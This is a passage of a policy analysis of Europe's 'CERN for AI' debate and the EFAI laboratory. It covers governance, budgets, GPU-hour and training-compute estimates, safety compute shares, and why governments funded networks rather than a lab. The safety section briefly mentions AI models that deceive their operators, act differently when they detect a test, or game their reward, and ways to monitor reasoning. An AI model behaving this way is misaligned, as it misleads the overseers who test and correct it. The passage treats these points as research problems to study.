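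AMD's role also limits what EFAI can do for European independence. At the Paris conference where the countries launched EFAI, von der Leyen said the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies and Europe should invest where dependence was riskiest. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that European companies also announced plans for large chip design centres. Those centres will do more to reduce dependence on American chips than EFAI can.

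Before the launch, CFG advised the organisers to combine technical and political members on boards and committees and to stop relying on consensus. The mixed membership is a change from CFG's own blueprint, whose main board had only political representatives. EFAI's founders could achieve this mix by copying CERN, where each country sends a scientist and an official.

CFG also wanted a leader with both scientific credibility and political skill, and pointed to Matt Clifford, who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. It warned that promising projects would show results at different times, so EFAI would have to keep moving money and computing power between them. Teams drawn from several countries and institutions would make this easier. This advice is especially good for EFAI because a government that lends a supercomputer may expect its own researchers to use it.

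### What the lab's design means for safety

The November 2025 announcement called for models that were more reliable and "more aligned with our values". CFG read the quoted phrase as a response to cultural worries, although it recalls the alignment problem in safety research. Addressing those worries would not solve the alignment problem, because a model could reflect European attitudes and still deceive its operators.

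"Reliable" is closer to safety, but it can just mean that a model makes fewer mistakes. CFG advised the organisers to define the word more precisely, with a mission centred on interpretability, robustness and human agency. It also said, citing Deloitte, that trustworthy systems have 26% higher adoption and so bring better returns. If so, companies already have a reason to pay for the parts of reliability that customers notice, and a non-profit should concentrate on the rest, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

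EFAI's research priorities make safety research more important, because safety methods made for language models may not carry over. Researchers can check a language model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans, although that reasoning is not always accurate. A system that uses a world model may plan entirely in numbers that nobody can read, but engineers might be able to check the results it predicts and block dangerous actions before it takes them. A system trained by reinforcement learning may learn to get its reward in ways its designers did not intend. A laboratory that develops these methods from the beginning could study such problems early if it assigned staff to do so.

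Under the EDIC rules, the director answers to the assembly for the whole laboratory, so without a further rule safety would be one of the director's many duties. The members could use the statutes to create a head of safety who can report directly to the assembly and whom the director cannot dismiss. Doing this now would cause no delay, since the members have to agree on statutes anyway.

The amounts announced at the launch are for the whole laboratory. Reserving 5% of the computing time for safety researchers would give them 5 million GPU-hours a year. Over five years, that is about six times what 5% of the public money firmly committed to a medium-sized gigafactory would buy. The assembly could also reserve part of the cash, because a safety team can do little with computing time if it cannot pay its engineers.

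The assembly could order a halt to a training run but, like CERN's council, would probably meet too rarely to do so in time, so in practice the decision would fall to the director. EFAI's unusual supply of computing power gives governments another option. A country whose supercomputer is hosting the run could have the machine's operators cancel it without asking the other six. This veto is crude because the lab could continue from a saved copy on another country's machine, and the host government might not know enough about the run to see any reason for concern.

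"Open science" can mean publishing only methods and results, or also the weights of every model. The difference will matter if EFAI builds something dangerous. CFG had expected the initiative to take on "security-sensitive and dual-use work" that needed careful oversight, and warned that it would attract spies and thieves. A laboratory doing such work needs an exception for dangerous results, which the Grand Challenge's openness rule left out.

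The AI Act would provide an outside check, mainly when a model is released, because it exempts much research and development before then. A training run using about a fourteenth of EFAI's yearly GPU-hours would cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk, on the assumptions used above for EUROPA. However, the Commission would be both a sponsor and the regulator, as with EUROPA.

The founders also hope that EFAI's research will lead to new start-ups. The lab's safety rules will not automatically apply to a company founded by a departing team, but a licence could require the company to keep testing the system and report serious failures. Investors may dislike such terms, so EFAI would do better to make them standard for every start-up than to negotiate them with each one.

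CFG expected the non-profit structure itself to protect researchers from the pressure to "release or perish". Non-profit status helps, but it doesn't guarantee that protection. OpenAI also began as a non-profit, in 2015, with $1 billion in pledges, but it received only a fraction of that money and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for computing power. Government control should make a similar change harder at EFAI, but it also brings political pressure. At the close of the Paris conference, President Emmanuel Macron said of the competition with the United States and China that "we want to win this race".

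### How much of CERN it copies

EFAI resembles CERN in its joint government backing and its emphasis on open research. It differs in how it gets its money and equipment.

| | CERN | EFAI as launched |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty of its own | An EDIC under EU law |
| Members | 25 states, five of them outside the EU | Seven founders, all in the EU |
| Main source of cash | National contributions based on income | Private partners |
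| Main equipment | Accelerators that CERN owns | Time on public computers |
| Length of commitment | Indefinite | Five years |
| Results | A duty to publish | "Open science" |
| Purpose | Pure science, with no military work | Research breakthroughs and new companies |

Of the features that Hoos and Irgens credit for CERN's success, EFAI most clearly lacks independence, since companies will fund it and the Commission helped to start it. They also want physical concentration, which EFAI may come closer to achieving. The founders promise a "dedicated" research lab, and its staff could work together in one city while their programs run on supercomputers elsewhere, as in the Centre for Future Generations' design.

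EFAI loses a good deal by having no founders from outside the EU. The United Kingdom is CERN's second-largest contributor, and CFG had again suggested including British, Swiss and Canadian partners. British participation would have especially helped with safety, because Britain's institute has spent several years testing frontier models and EFAI will have to find people who can do the same.

EFAI's five-year commitment is long by the standards of the EU's other AI programmes, but short for a laboratory meant to do work that investors find too slow. CERN can plan an accelerator decades ahead because its members keep paying unless they leave. EFAI's director will have to ask for more money and computing time by about 2031, possibly before the most ambitious projects produce any results.

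## Budgets and computing power compared

EFAI's first stage is worth more than €1 billion over five years, while the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposed €30–35 billion over three. Because the periods differ, these totals are comparable only as annual sums. The table converts LAION's dollar figure to euros at the rate used in McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), where €10 billion equals $11.4 billion.

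| Design or programme | Total | Years | Per year | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE's 2018 plan | about €10 billion | 10 | €1 billion | EU, governments, industry | Proposed |
| LAION's facility | €4.4 billion for chips | One-off | – | Governments | Proposed |
| CLAIRE and euRobotics moonshot | €100 billion | 6 | €16.7 billion | Governments | Proposed |
| Renda's programme | €100–120 billion | 7 | €14–17 billion | EU, governments, foundations | Proposed |
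| CFG's laboratory | €30–35 billion | 3 | €10–11.7 billion | EU, governments, companies | Proposed |
| Gigafactories, public purchases | about €2 billion | 5 | €400 million | EU and governments, half each | EU half secured |
| EFAI, cash | €800 million | 5 | €160 million | Companies | Committed |
| EFAI, computing time | 500 million GPU-hours | 5 | 100 million GPU-hours | Governments | Planned |

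EFAI's cash and the EU's firm payments to gigafactories come to about €360 million a year, or 3% of what CFG asked for. The EU may pay the gigafactories more later. The maximum EU contributions listed in eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* total €5 billion, five times the firm amount.

RAISE is hard to place on this scale because its €107 million pilot has separate funding for computing. Gülen (2025), in *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*, also mentions €75 million for training new AI researchers.

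The proposals also look larger beside the EU's other spending when costs are compared by year. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment* compares the cost of its laboratory to a third of Horizon Europe's budget. But Horizon Europe spreads its €95 billion over seven years, about €13.6 billion a year, while the laboratory would spend its money in three. The laboratory would therefore cost roughly three-quarters as much a year as Horizon Europe, and the moonshot would have cost more a year than Horizon Europe. Yet Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres in 2024, according to Juijn and colleagues, about as much as the moonshot would have cost in a year.

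### What a chip and a GPU-hour cost

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) design is the only one with an itemised budget. Juijn and colleagues allow €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, €5 billion for the connections between them, €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other operations. The total is €31.5 billion, which CFG rounds up to €35 billion in its online summary.

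The energy figure looks too high. Juijn and colleagues assume 470 megawatts of computing equipment in use 80% of the time, another 25% for cooling and other overheads, and a price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three years, that comes to about €0.9 billion. The difference hardly affects the total, because electricity prices matter little to the budget of a laboratory like this. McNeil reports that power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, but doubling the price Juijn and colleagues assumed would add less than 3% to the total. Finding a site with enough power could still be difficult.

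Each superchip contains two AI chips, so the laboratory would have 400,000. The equipment and buildings would cost about €61,000 per chip. According to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025), the €20 billion InvestAI fund was meant for four gigafactories with around 100,000 chips each, or about €50,000 per chip. LAION's price was about €44,000 per chip. These figures are close enough that the proposals' budgets must differ mostly because they cover different numbers of chips, periods of time and other expenses.

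The same budget implies a rough cost per GPU-hour. Over three years, 400,000 chips provide about 10.5 billion hours. Excluding staff, the laboratory would cost €27 billion, or €2.57 per hour. If the chips were idle a fifth of the time, the cost would rise to €3.21 per hour used. These are costs, not market rates. A commercial provider would add a profit but could also keep renting out the chips after the third year.

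EFAI's computing time is worth €257 million a year at €2.57 an hour. Adding the private cash brings its resources to about €417 million a year, or 4% of CFG's annual budget. Over five years they would be worth €2.1 billion, about twice the "more than 1bn EUR" that the Élysée announced. If that figure meant exactly €1 billion and included the computing time, each hour would be worth only 40 cents, so the founders probably left most of the computing time out of it.

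However, the amount of computing in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. The B200 chips in CFG's design can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as the older H100. If EFAI's members lend it H100s, each hour is worth closer to €1 at the same cost per operation, and the estimate of EFAI's resources falls to about €260 million a year.

### The largest training run EFAI could do

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 chips running nonstop for a year. The estimated size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's maximum operations per second, by the share of that maximum it achieves in practice, and by the length of the run in seconds.

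An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. A well-run project might achieve 40% of this, or 400 trillion. For a B200 the equivalent is about 1,000 trillion. If the run lasts 90 days, the result depends mainly on how many chips EFAI can use together:

| Arrangement | Operations with H100s | Operations with B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries each host a seventh of the chips, and the run uses one site | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
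| All 11,400 chips are at one site | 3.5 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| EFAI uses a whole year's hours in 90 days, on 46,000 chips at one site | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

If each country lent its share separately and the chips were H100s, EFAI's largest 90-day run would use about half as many operations as the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If the same chips were in one place, the run would use three and a half times the threshold.

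The last arrangement is unlikely. It needs more chips than a large gigafactory must have when it opens, and nearly twice the capacity of JUPITER. It would also leave no computing time that year for failed runs or for experiments, which are the main purpose of a research laboratory.

The leading companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so any figure for the largest runs of 2026 is an extrapolation. Juijn and colleagues put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 10^25 operations. They also say that the largest run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as much computation as the largest of 2010, an average increase of 5.9-fold a year. If growth had continued at that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use around 2 × 10^27 operations. If it had slowed to 3.5-fold a year, the rate at which CFG says costs grow, they would use around 4 × 10^26.

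With 11,400 H100s at one site, EFAI could do between a twelfth and a sixtieth of that. On either growth rate, the leading companies were doing this much in about 2024, and EFAI does not open until 2027. One of CFG's five proposed compute hubs, with 80,000 B200s, could do about 18 times as much as EFAI in the same 90 days.

### How quickly a fixed budget falls behind

In September 2024, CFG estimated that its laboratory would cost €31.5 billion. Two years later, Monika Schnitzer's group estimated that a serious attempt to catch up with the frontier would cost about €800 billion over three years, 25 times as much. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, CFG's figure would rise to roughly €390 billion in two years, so rising costs could explain most of the difference. The rest may reflect a difference in scope, since catching up with several American companies is a bigger task than founding one laboratory.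 Either way, €30–35 billion is no longer a realistic budget for competing at the frontier.

EFAI's yearly computing time is also fixed. If the largest runs elsewhere grew 3.5-fold a year, they would be 150 times their starting size after four years. At 5.9-fold a year, they would be about 1,200 times their starting size.

Replacing H100s with B200s would multiply EFAI's computation by 2.5, but this would make up for only six to nine months of growth at the frontier. A GPU-hour also counts the same whatever the chip, so the members could meet a promise of 100 million GPU-hours with ageing machines. The gigafactory tender measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which prevents this. EFAI's statutes could do the same and raise the required amount each year.

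Falling costs also work in EFAI's favour. Juijn and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released a little over a year after GPT-4, seemed to perform about as well and was 100 to 200 times cheaper to use. In early 2025 Petropoulos and colleagues argued that the richest developer would not necessarily win, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had done well with relatively few resources.

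This is a good argument for a laboratory that tries new methods, but a weaker one for trying to match the leaders. Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had to build large models before it could make such an efficient small one. Rich companies can also use any published improvement on far more chips, so EFAI's models could get much better every year and still fall further behind.

### What 10% or 30% would buy for safety

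If EFAI's members reserved 10% or 30% of the computing time, safety researchers would get the following, assuming H100s for the training runs and €2.57 an hour for the value:

| | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours a year | 10 million | 30 million |
| Chips running without a break | 1,140 | 3,420 |
| Value | €26 million | €77 million |
| Complete training runs of 10^25 operations | 1 | 4 |

Even the smaller share is large by the standards of earlier EU programmes. In 2024, the four start-ups that won the Large AI Grand Challenge shared 8 million computing hours, according to a text on the Commission's AI measures published by AIN7, a French engineers' association. With 10% of EFAI's computing time, safety researchers could run five projects of that size every year.

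Much safety research needs far less computing power. Suppose a team wants to test an open model with 400 billion parameters, the minimum size for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The team gives the model 10,000 long tasks, and it produces a million tokens (pieces of words) on each. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for every token, so the whole test takes about 8 × 10^21 operations. Chips are much less efficient at producing text than at training. If they reached a tenth of their top speed, the test would use about 22,000 GPU-hours. The 10% share would be enough for 450 such tests a year.

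Interpretability research also needs enough memory to hold the model. At two bytes per parameter, 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the researchers need at least ten chips, and in practice they would probably use two servers with eight chips each. Running those 16 chips all year takes 140,000 GPU-hours, so the 10% share could support about 70 such teams.

Some interpretability projects would need much more than this. Juijn and colleagues write that further progress in the field "seems to require large amounts of compute". Researchers who train additional models to decode a large model's internal activity can use many more chips. But if each team needed ten times as many, there would still be enough chips for seven teams.

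The experiments that need a lot of computing power are those in which researchers have to train a large model themselves. They might want to know when during training a model starts to behave differently in tests, or whether a safety method that works on a small model still works on a big one. For the second question, they should train two otherwise identical models, one with the method and one without. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million GPU-hours, so the pair takes 14 million. In one year, a 10% share would not be enough for one pair, while a 30% share would be enough for two.

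Training these models would still take only about as much computation as training GPT-4 did. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable systems, which researchers could not train even with all of EFAI's computing time. To study one, they would need access to a company's model.

Reserving 30% would reduce EFAI's largest possible run by 30%. At the growth rates above, that would put the laboratory two to three and a half months further behind the frontier, while reserving 10% would set it back by a month at most. Both delays are small for a laboratory that will start about three years behind.

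EFAI would need more safety researchers to use a larger share of its computing time. If it employed 320 people and 10% of them worked on safety, 10% of the computing time would give each of those 32 researchers the equivalent of 36 chips running all year. That is plenty for most experiments, although CFG's laboratory would have had 133 newer chips per employee. If EFAI reserved 30% of the computing time for safety but hired only five safety researchers, they could not use most of it, and the director would have a good reason to give the spare hours to the teams building models.

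## Why no proposal was adopted in full

The European Commission says it is delivering a CERN for AI, so it never announced a refusal or gave reasons for one. The reasons have to be inferred from what officials said about the programmes they chose, from reporting, and from the order of events. A full explanation has to cover both why governments spent far less than the advocates asked for and why, until December 2026, they spent it on networks and data centres without founding a laboratory. Some of the usual explanations account for only one of these.

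### Scientists disagreed about the design

If disagreement among scientists had put governments off, officials would probably have mentioned it when they explained their choices. One official, Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, came close in September 2025 when she explained why RAISE would be distributed. Science|Business' *Commission to adopt AI in science strategy on October 7* reports her saying that contacts with the scientific community had persuaded the Commission to connect and strengthen what Europe already had "instead of creating new infrastructures".

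European scientists wanted different things. CLAIRE campaigned for a hub, while ELLIS still aims for a "multi-centric research laboratory" and counts 43 sites in 16 countries, according to ELLIS Unit Graz's *About ELLIS*. In EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025), Europe's intergovernmental research organisations, which work in fields from particle physics to astronomy, offered their own governance models as a foundation. CFG dismissed earlier proposals as focused on AI in science and academia. That description fits the science advisers' institute but not CLAIRE's moonshot. Officials who preferred a cheaper or more dispersed option could find respected scientists who supported at least part of it.

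The Commission gave four networks about €50 million between them, less than anyone in the debate had asked for. Even ELLIS, whose plan was the most distributed, wanted €30 million a year for each of its laboratories. The scientists' disagreement can explain why the Commission chose a distributed form, but not why it provided so little money.

Governments also did not need a united field before acting. More than 2,100 experts backed CLAIRE within ninety days in 2018, but it got no laboratory. Thirty leading researchers supported France, Germany and the Commission as they prepared what became EFAI, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, but the three had already announced the initiative by then.

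### Governments wanted their own sites

Hoos and Irgens complained in 2023 that the Commission returned its AI money to the member states "through a plethora of modest investments". A government that expects its share of the money back has little reason to pay for a laboratory in another country.

The competition to host gigafactories fits this explanation. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen welcomes "massive interest" in setting up artificial intelligence 'gigafactories'*. Forum Europa's *The EU to Boost Technological Sovereignty with AI Gigafactories and Data Centres* reports that it had expected to need four or five sites, and the call a year later allowed for up to seven. CEPS (2025) accepted spreading the smaller AI factories widely, but advised concentrating the gigafactories in the countries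 with the cleanest and cheapest electricity.

The two largest countries behind EFAI also had plans of their own. Just before the Paris summit of February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in the French AI sector. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a competition that it presents as a way to create three frontier laboratories for Europe.

Companies were behind many of the gigafactory proposals, so the number of sites partly reflects investors hoping for public customers. There is even less evidence about a laboratory. A Commission source predicted in 2024 that states would struggle to agree on a single location, but no proposal got far enough to test this. Governments evidently like to spread funding widely, so it is reasonable to guess that they would have blocked a hub because it was in another country's capital.

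### The budget was already fixed

A fixed EU budget should force new programmes to take money from old ones and anything large to wait until 2028, and both happened. Science|Business' *EU to invest €50B to ‘supercharge’ innovation in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the EU's first contribution to InvestAI was to come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, and that the trade association DigitalEurope observed that "none of it" was "fresh". For RAISE, the Commission postponed both a full-size version and a "moonshot" on next-generation AI to the research programme that begins in 2028.

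The available money also moved slowly. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) reports that most RAISE projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning researcher at EMBL, complained at the launch that teams with Horizon grants were still bound by plans written before ChatGPT existed. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, agreed that scientists should be able to change their plans.

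The dates weaken this explanation. CLAIRE and ELLIS published their plans in the first half of 2018, and the EU did not adopt its 2021–2027 budget until December 2020, so governments had more than two years to include a laboratory in it.

The EU's budget was large enough for the hub that CLAIRE proposed in 2018. In October 2025 the Commission wanted to double Horizon Europe's annual spending on AI to more than €3 billion, according to Science|Business' *AI in Science strategy will bring “structure” to spending*. The programme must therefore already have been spending around €1.5 billion a year, more than CLAIRE had asked for annually. The EU and its member states had also committed €10 billion to AI factories, about the same as CLAIRE's total for ten years. A fixed budget did, however, rule out CFG's laboratory, which would have cost about three-quarters as much a year as the whole of Horizon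 Europe.

The member states could also have paid for a laboratory themselves, as CERN's founders did. The project needed national money, but that does not explain why governments did not offer any.

### The Commission put computing power first

The Commission changed how it referred to CERN in stages. Von der Leyen promised a research council like CERN in her political guidelines. Her later instructions to the research commissioner kept the council but dropped the mention of CERN, and listed a new task first, a strategy to "increase the uptake of AI by European scientists". Gomez's presentation, *Towards a European Strategy for AI in science*, shows the two passages side by side. In its AI plan of April 2025, the Commission linked CERN to data centres instead, writing that the inspiration for gigafactories "comes from the ambition that underlies CERN" (quoted in AIwire, 2025).

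The Commission's funding also favoured gigafactories over RAISE. It gave the RAISE pilot €107 million from Horizon Europe and set aside €600 million from the same programme for gigafactories. Because both sums came from one research budget, they are better evidence of a preference than the €20 billion headline figure. The €600 million is meant to buy access for researchers and start-ups, so it still supports science, but it pays for chips rather than a research team.

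Officials gave several reasons for these choices:

- Von der Leyen wanted developers to compete on "how innovative they are", and not just on how many chips or how much money they have.
- Russo thought that RAISE could give a biologist in Copenhagen and a humanities scholar in Rome the same access to large-scale AI, which a single institute would do less well.
- Another Commission official called AI for science an "empty" space, because the United States and China spend heavily on it without a strategy.
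- Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, said Europe was "not really trying to chase the train now" and would prepare for whatever came after large language models.

The first two reasons are good ones for funding computing power and shared services, but neither is a reason against a laboratory as well. The third is weak, since the official conceded that both rivals put "a lot of money" into the field, and scientists can do a great deal with money even without a strategy. Stirbat's reason favours a laboratory, because someone has to invent the next kind of AI. EFAI has since adopted much the same aim.

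Some of the main advocates of a CERN for AI supported the Commission's plan. Bálint Pataki, a co-author of CFG's blueprint, said in February 2025 that gigafactories were the right vehicle for one. His colleague Max Reddel called the money "very promising" but asked who would run the sites and how. Nebojša Nakićenović, deputy chair of the science advisers, thought the plan a "great initiative" (Hogan, 2025, *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*). These advocates therefore treated computing power as a first step. They may have had little choice, but their support made it easier for the Commission to say that it was keeping its promise.

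### The case that none of this is a CERN

Hoos and Irgens did not accept the first instalment. In February 2026 they accused the Commission of "playing with words", by which they meant that it had taken a popular idea, changed its meaning and presented the result as the real thing. The gigafactories and RAISE do badly on the six features that they think made CERN successful:

| Feature of CERN | Gigafactories | RAISE |
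|---|---|---|
| A treaty | Contracts with EuroHPC | Grants from Horizon Europe |
| Independence from industry, governments and the Commission | Companies own the sites | The Commission coordinates it |
| Scientists and officials on the governing body | Officials only | A secretariat |
| Stable long-term funding | Public purchases for five years | A pilot, with more possible from 2028 |
| Physical concentration | Up to seven sites | No physical institute |
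| Researchers who visit and return home | Researchers come as customers | Some exchange through networks |

Other critics, who did not share the wish for a hub, had a similar view of RAISE. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association, which had asked for a distributed approach, called it "a process rather than a structure". Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on AI, attended three sessions about RAISE at its launch and still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms".

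The Commission has more or less conceded that the CERN name is not meant literally. Von der Leyen said in Paris that she wanted to "replicate the success of CERN". Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that when a Swiss journalist asked whether Switzerland, CERN's host, could take part, a Commission spokeswoman replied that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic.

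Hoos and Irgens are right that the programmes are not a CERN, but they can still be useful. For a climate scientist who needs a week on a large machine, EuroHPC is better than a treaty that might take four years to ratify. Matteo Cinelli, a computer scientist in Rome, feared the opposite about gigafactories, that they would become "slow, centralised institutions with limited access". The stronger complaint is that the Commission made it harder to ask for an actual CERN for AI by using CERN's name for other things, because a minister could reasonably think that Europe already had one.

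### CERN was a poor model

CERN's physicists share one set of accelerators, and no company was trying to build better ones. AI researchers have less need to share one machine, and they compete with some of the richest companies in the world. If these differences had been why no proposal was adopted in full, officials would probably have rejected the comparison with CERN.

Nicole Grobert, who chaired the EU's science advisers, said that a physical institute in one place was outdated in an era of home working, according to Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024). A Commission official suggested Elixir, which links biological databases in many countries, as a better model. Swissinfo attributes the EU's choice of several hubs to a difference in purpose, since CERN does basic research while the EU also wants products and companies.

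Hoos and Irgens reply that the likeness between CERN and a European AI laboratory is political. In the early 1950s Europe was losing its best physicists to the United States, and no European country could compete alone with the Americans or the Soviets. That is fair, and it means CERN did have rivals. But a European physicist lost little when an American laboratory made a discovery first, because the Americans published it. A European AI laboratory that comes second may have to buy access to a model whose workings the winner keeps secret.

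Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that governments had not founded CERN just to build "bigger and bigger facilities", and he wanted a CERN for AI to concentrate on uses that benefit citizens. Jones, the Commission and CAIRNE all appealed to CERN but wanted three different institutions. The vagueness of the comparison probably helped to make the idea popular, and then made it easy to dilute.

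### Public pay is too low

CFG warned in 2024 that companies could easily outbid a public AI project for staff, and cited a study that found that 55% of top AI talent was in the United States and Britain. ELLIS had given similar warnings since its first letter. EFAI's founders seem to have agreed, because competitive salaries were among the first things they promised.

Uncompetitive pay is a good reason to think that a laboratory might fail, but there is little evidence that it stopped governments from creating one. None of the officials quoted above gave pay as a reason for choosing networks or data centres. Some public bodies have also hired well. CFG cites Geoffrey Irving, who joined Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Paul Christiano, who joined the American one. Both were prominent safety researchers, which suggests that a public laboratory may find it easier to recruit for safety than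 for building chatbots, where it has fewer advantages over companies.

### What the seven countries avoided

In December 2026, seven European countries launched the EFAI laboratory, after eight years in which the EU as a whole had not launched one. This is what one would expect if size and the EU budget had been the main obstacles. The seven needed nobody else's agreement, and a combination of private pledges and public computing time let them go ahead before the next EU budget. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) both put this combination at the centre of the project.

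The institution still has no agreed location. In February 2026, a few weeks before the planned launch, MLex reported that funding, location and leadership were all undecided. The launch was then delayed to December, and the statutes still have to specify the official seat. Public supercomputers can stay where they are, so governments don't have to agree on a new site for them, but the researchers will still need offices.

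Another agreement from the same autumn gives some support to the idea that countries want their own share. Krempl (2026) reports in *Europe's billion-euro offensive* that 19 EU countries joined a project to direct more than €10 billion into industrial AI. The project is an "important project of common European interest", under which each government normally subsidises companies on its own territory. By comparison, seven countries signed up for a shared laboratory with a tenth of the money. Ministers may also care more about industry than about research.

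EFAI is a weak test of these explanations because too much changed at once. The group shrank, private partners joined, the Commission helped instead of offering a substitute, and the project was much cheaper than anything CFG or CLAIRE had recently proposed. EFAI shows that a few governments can start a small laboratory without settling the old arguments, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could have agreed on a large one.

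AI research may not have been important enough to heads of government, which would explain both the long delay and the modest result. In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), 100 experts said frontier AI had to "become a political priority", so they presumably thought it was not one yet. This explanation is hard to test, because almost any project that governments decline to fund can be called a low priority.

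### Whether safety made a difference

There is little evidence that a safety mandate won support from governments worried about dangerous models, or lost it among those worried about falling behind. None of the officials who explained these programmes said that a proposal was too cautious, or that its safety work was the reason to fund it.

Von der Leyen's 2024 promise was already about competing, so the record does not fit well with the idea that the EU had an earlier safety-minded plan that competitiveness pushed out. Juijn and colleagues quote her introduction to the promise, in which she wanted Europe to concentrate on "becoming a global leader in AI innovation". Advisers or advocates also dropped two of the most specific safety bodies in any of the designs, SAPEA's institute for monitoring dangers and CFG's risk unit, before ministers could decide on them. SAPEA's institute was dropped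 three months before von der Leyen's promise.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) tried to use the interest in competitiveness to get safety funded. In an October 2024 opinion article, it argued that trustworthy AI was where European developers could "steal a march on global competitors". Pataki said after the Paris summit that Europe should not try to remake ChatGPT, and that trustworthy AI was a niche it could still lead because others were neglecting safety. The approach got CFG a hearing. Petropoulos and colleagues thank Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's political group, for her comments on their blueprint, but this does not show that she would vote to fund it.

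Arguing for safety because it wins customers' trust makes safety depend on sales. A government that accepts this argument will pay for whatever makes customers trust a product, and will lose interest if they buy the product anyway. By early 2025 investors were complaining about the rules meant to create this trust. Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network said that the AI Act and the EU's data protection law made it hard for investors to choose Europe. Von der Leyen defended the Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, but promised to cut red tape. Two months later the Commission presented its gigafactory plans together with plans to simplify several laws, including the AI Act's reporting requirements, according to Eunews (2025).

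A government could relax its rules while paying more for research. The Commission still used the language of safety. Von der Leyen called InvestAI "the largest public-private partnership in the world for the development of trustworthy AI". But in the text of her Paris speech published by the European Commission (2025), her example of doing things "safely" was hospitals training models on their own scans and genetic data, which is a matter of data protection. Ljubiša Bojić, a Serbian researcher who had led a 2024 paper on a CERN for AI, welcomed the plan but asked for research on alignment and proper testing environments, which it lacked.

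Sovereignty became more prominent in the plans for the laboratory itself. The European Commission asked about "competitiveness, sovereignty and security" when it invited experts to its forum on frontier AI (*Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*). France and Germany had promised more reliable models in November 2025. None of the four research priorities that MLex listed three months later was about reliability, and the Élysée promised progress in "sovereign" AI in the title of its launch announcement in December. At the conference where the seven countries launched EFAI, Macron said that Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate, according to Hürriyet Daily News. This may prove to be only a change of emphasis, since the founders have not yet published a full research programme.

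RAISE is the best evidence that the turn to competitiveness did not exclude safety entirely. Its second pillar covers research on AI itself, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) praised the Commission for including safety and robustness there. CFG's earlier submission, *RAISE the bar*, had urged the Commission to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and stop relying on separate systems for each sector. But the calls that Science|Business listed at the launch were mostly for work in specific fields. They covered models in fields such as materials science and climate research, networks in materials, farming and the environment, laboratory automation, and doctoral training. None was specifically for safety, though doctoral students might choose to work on it.
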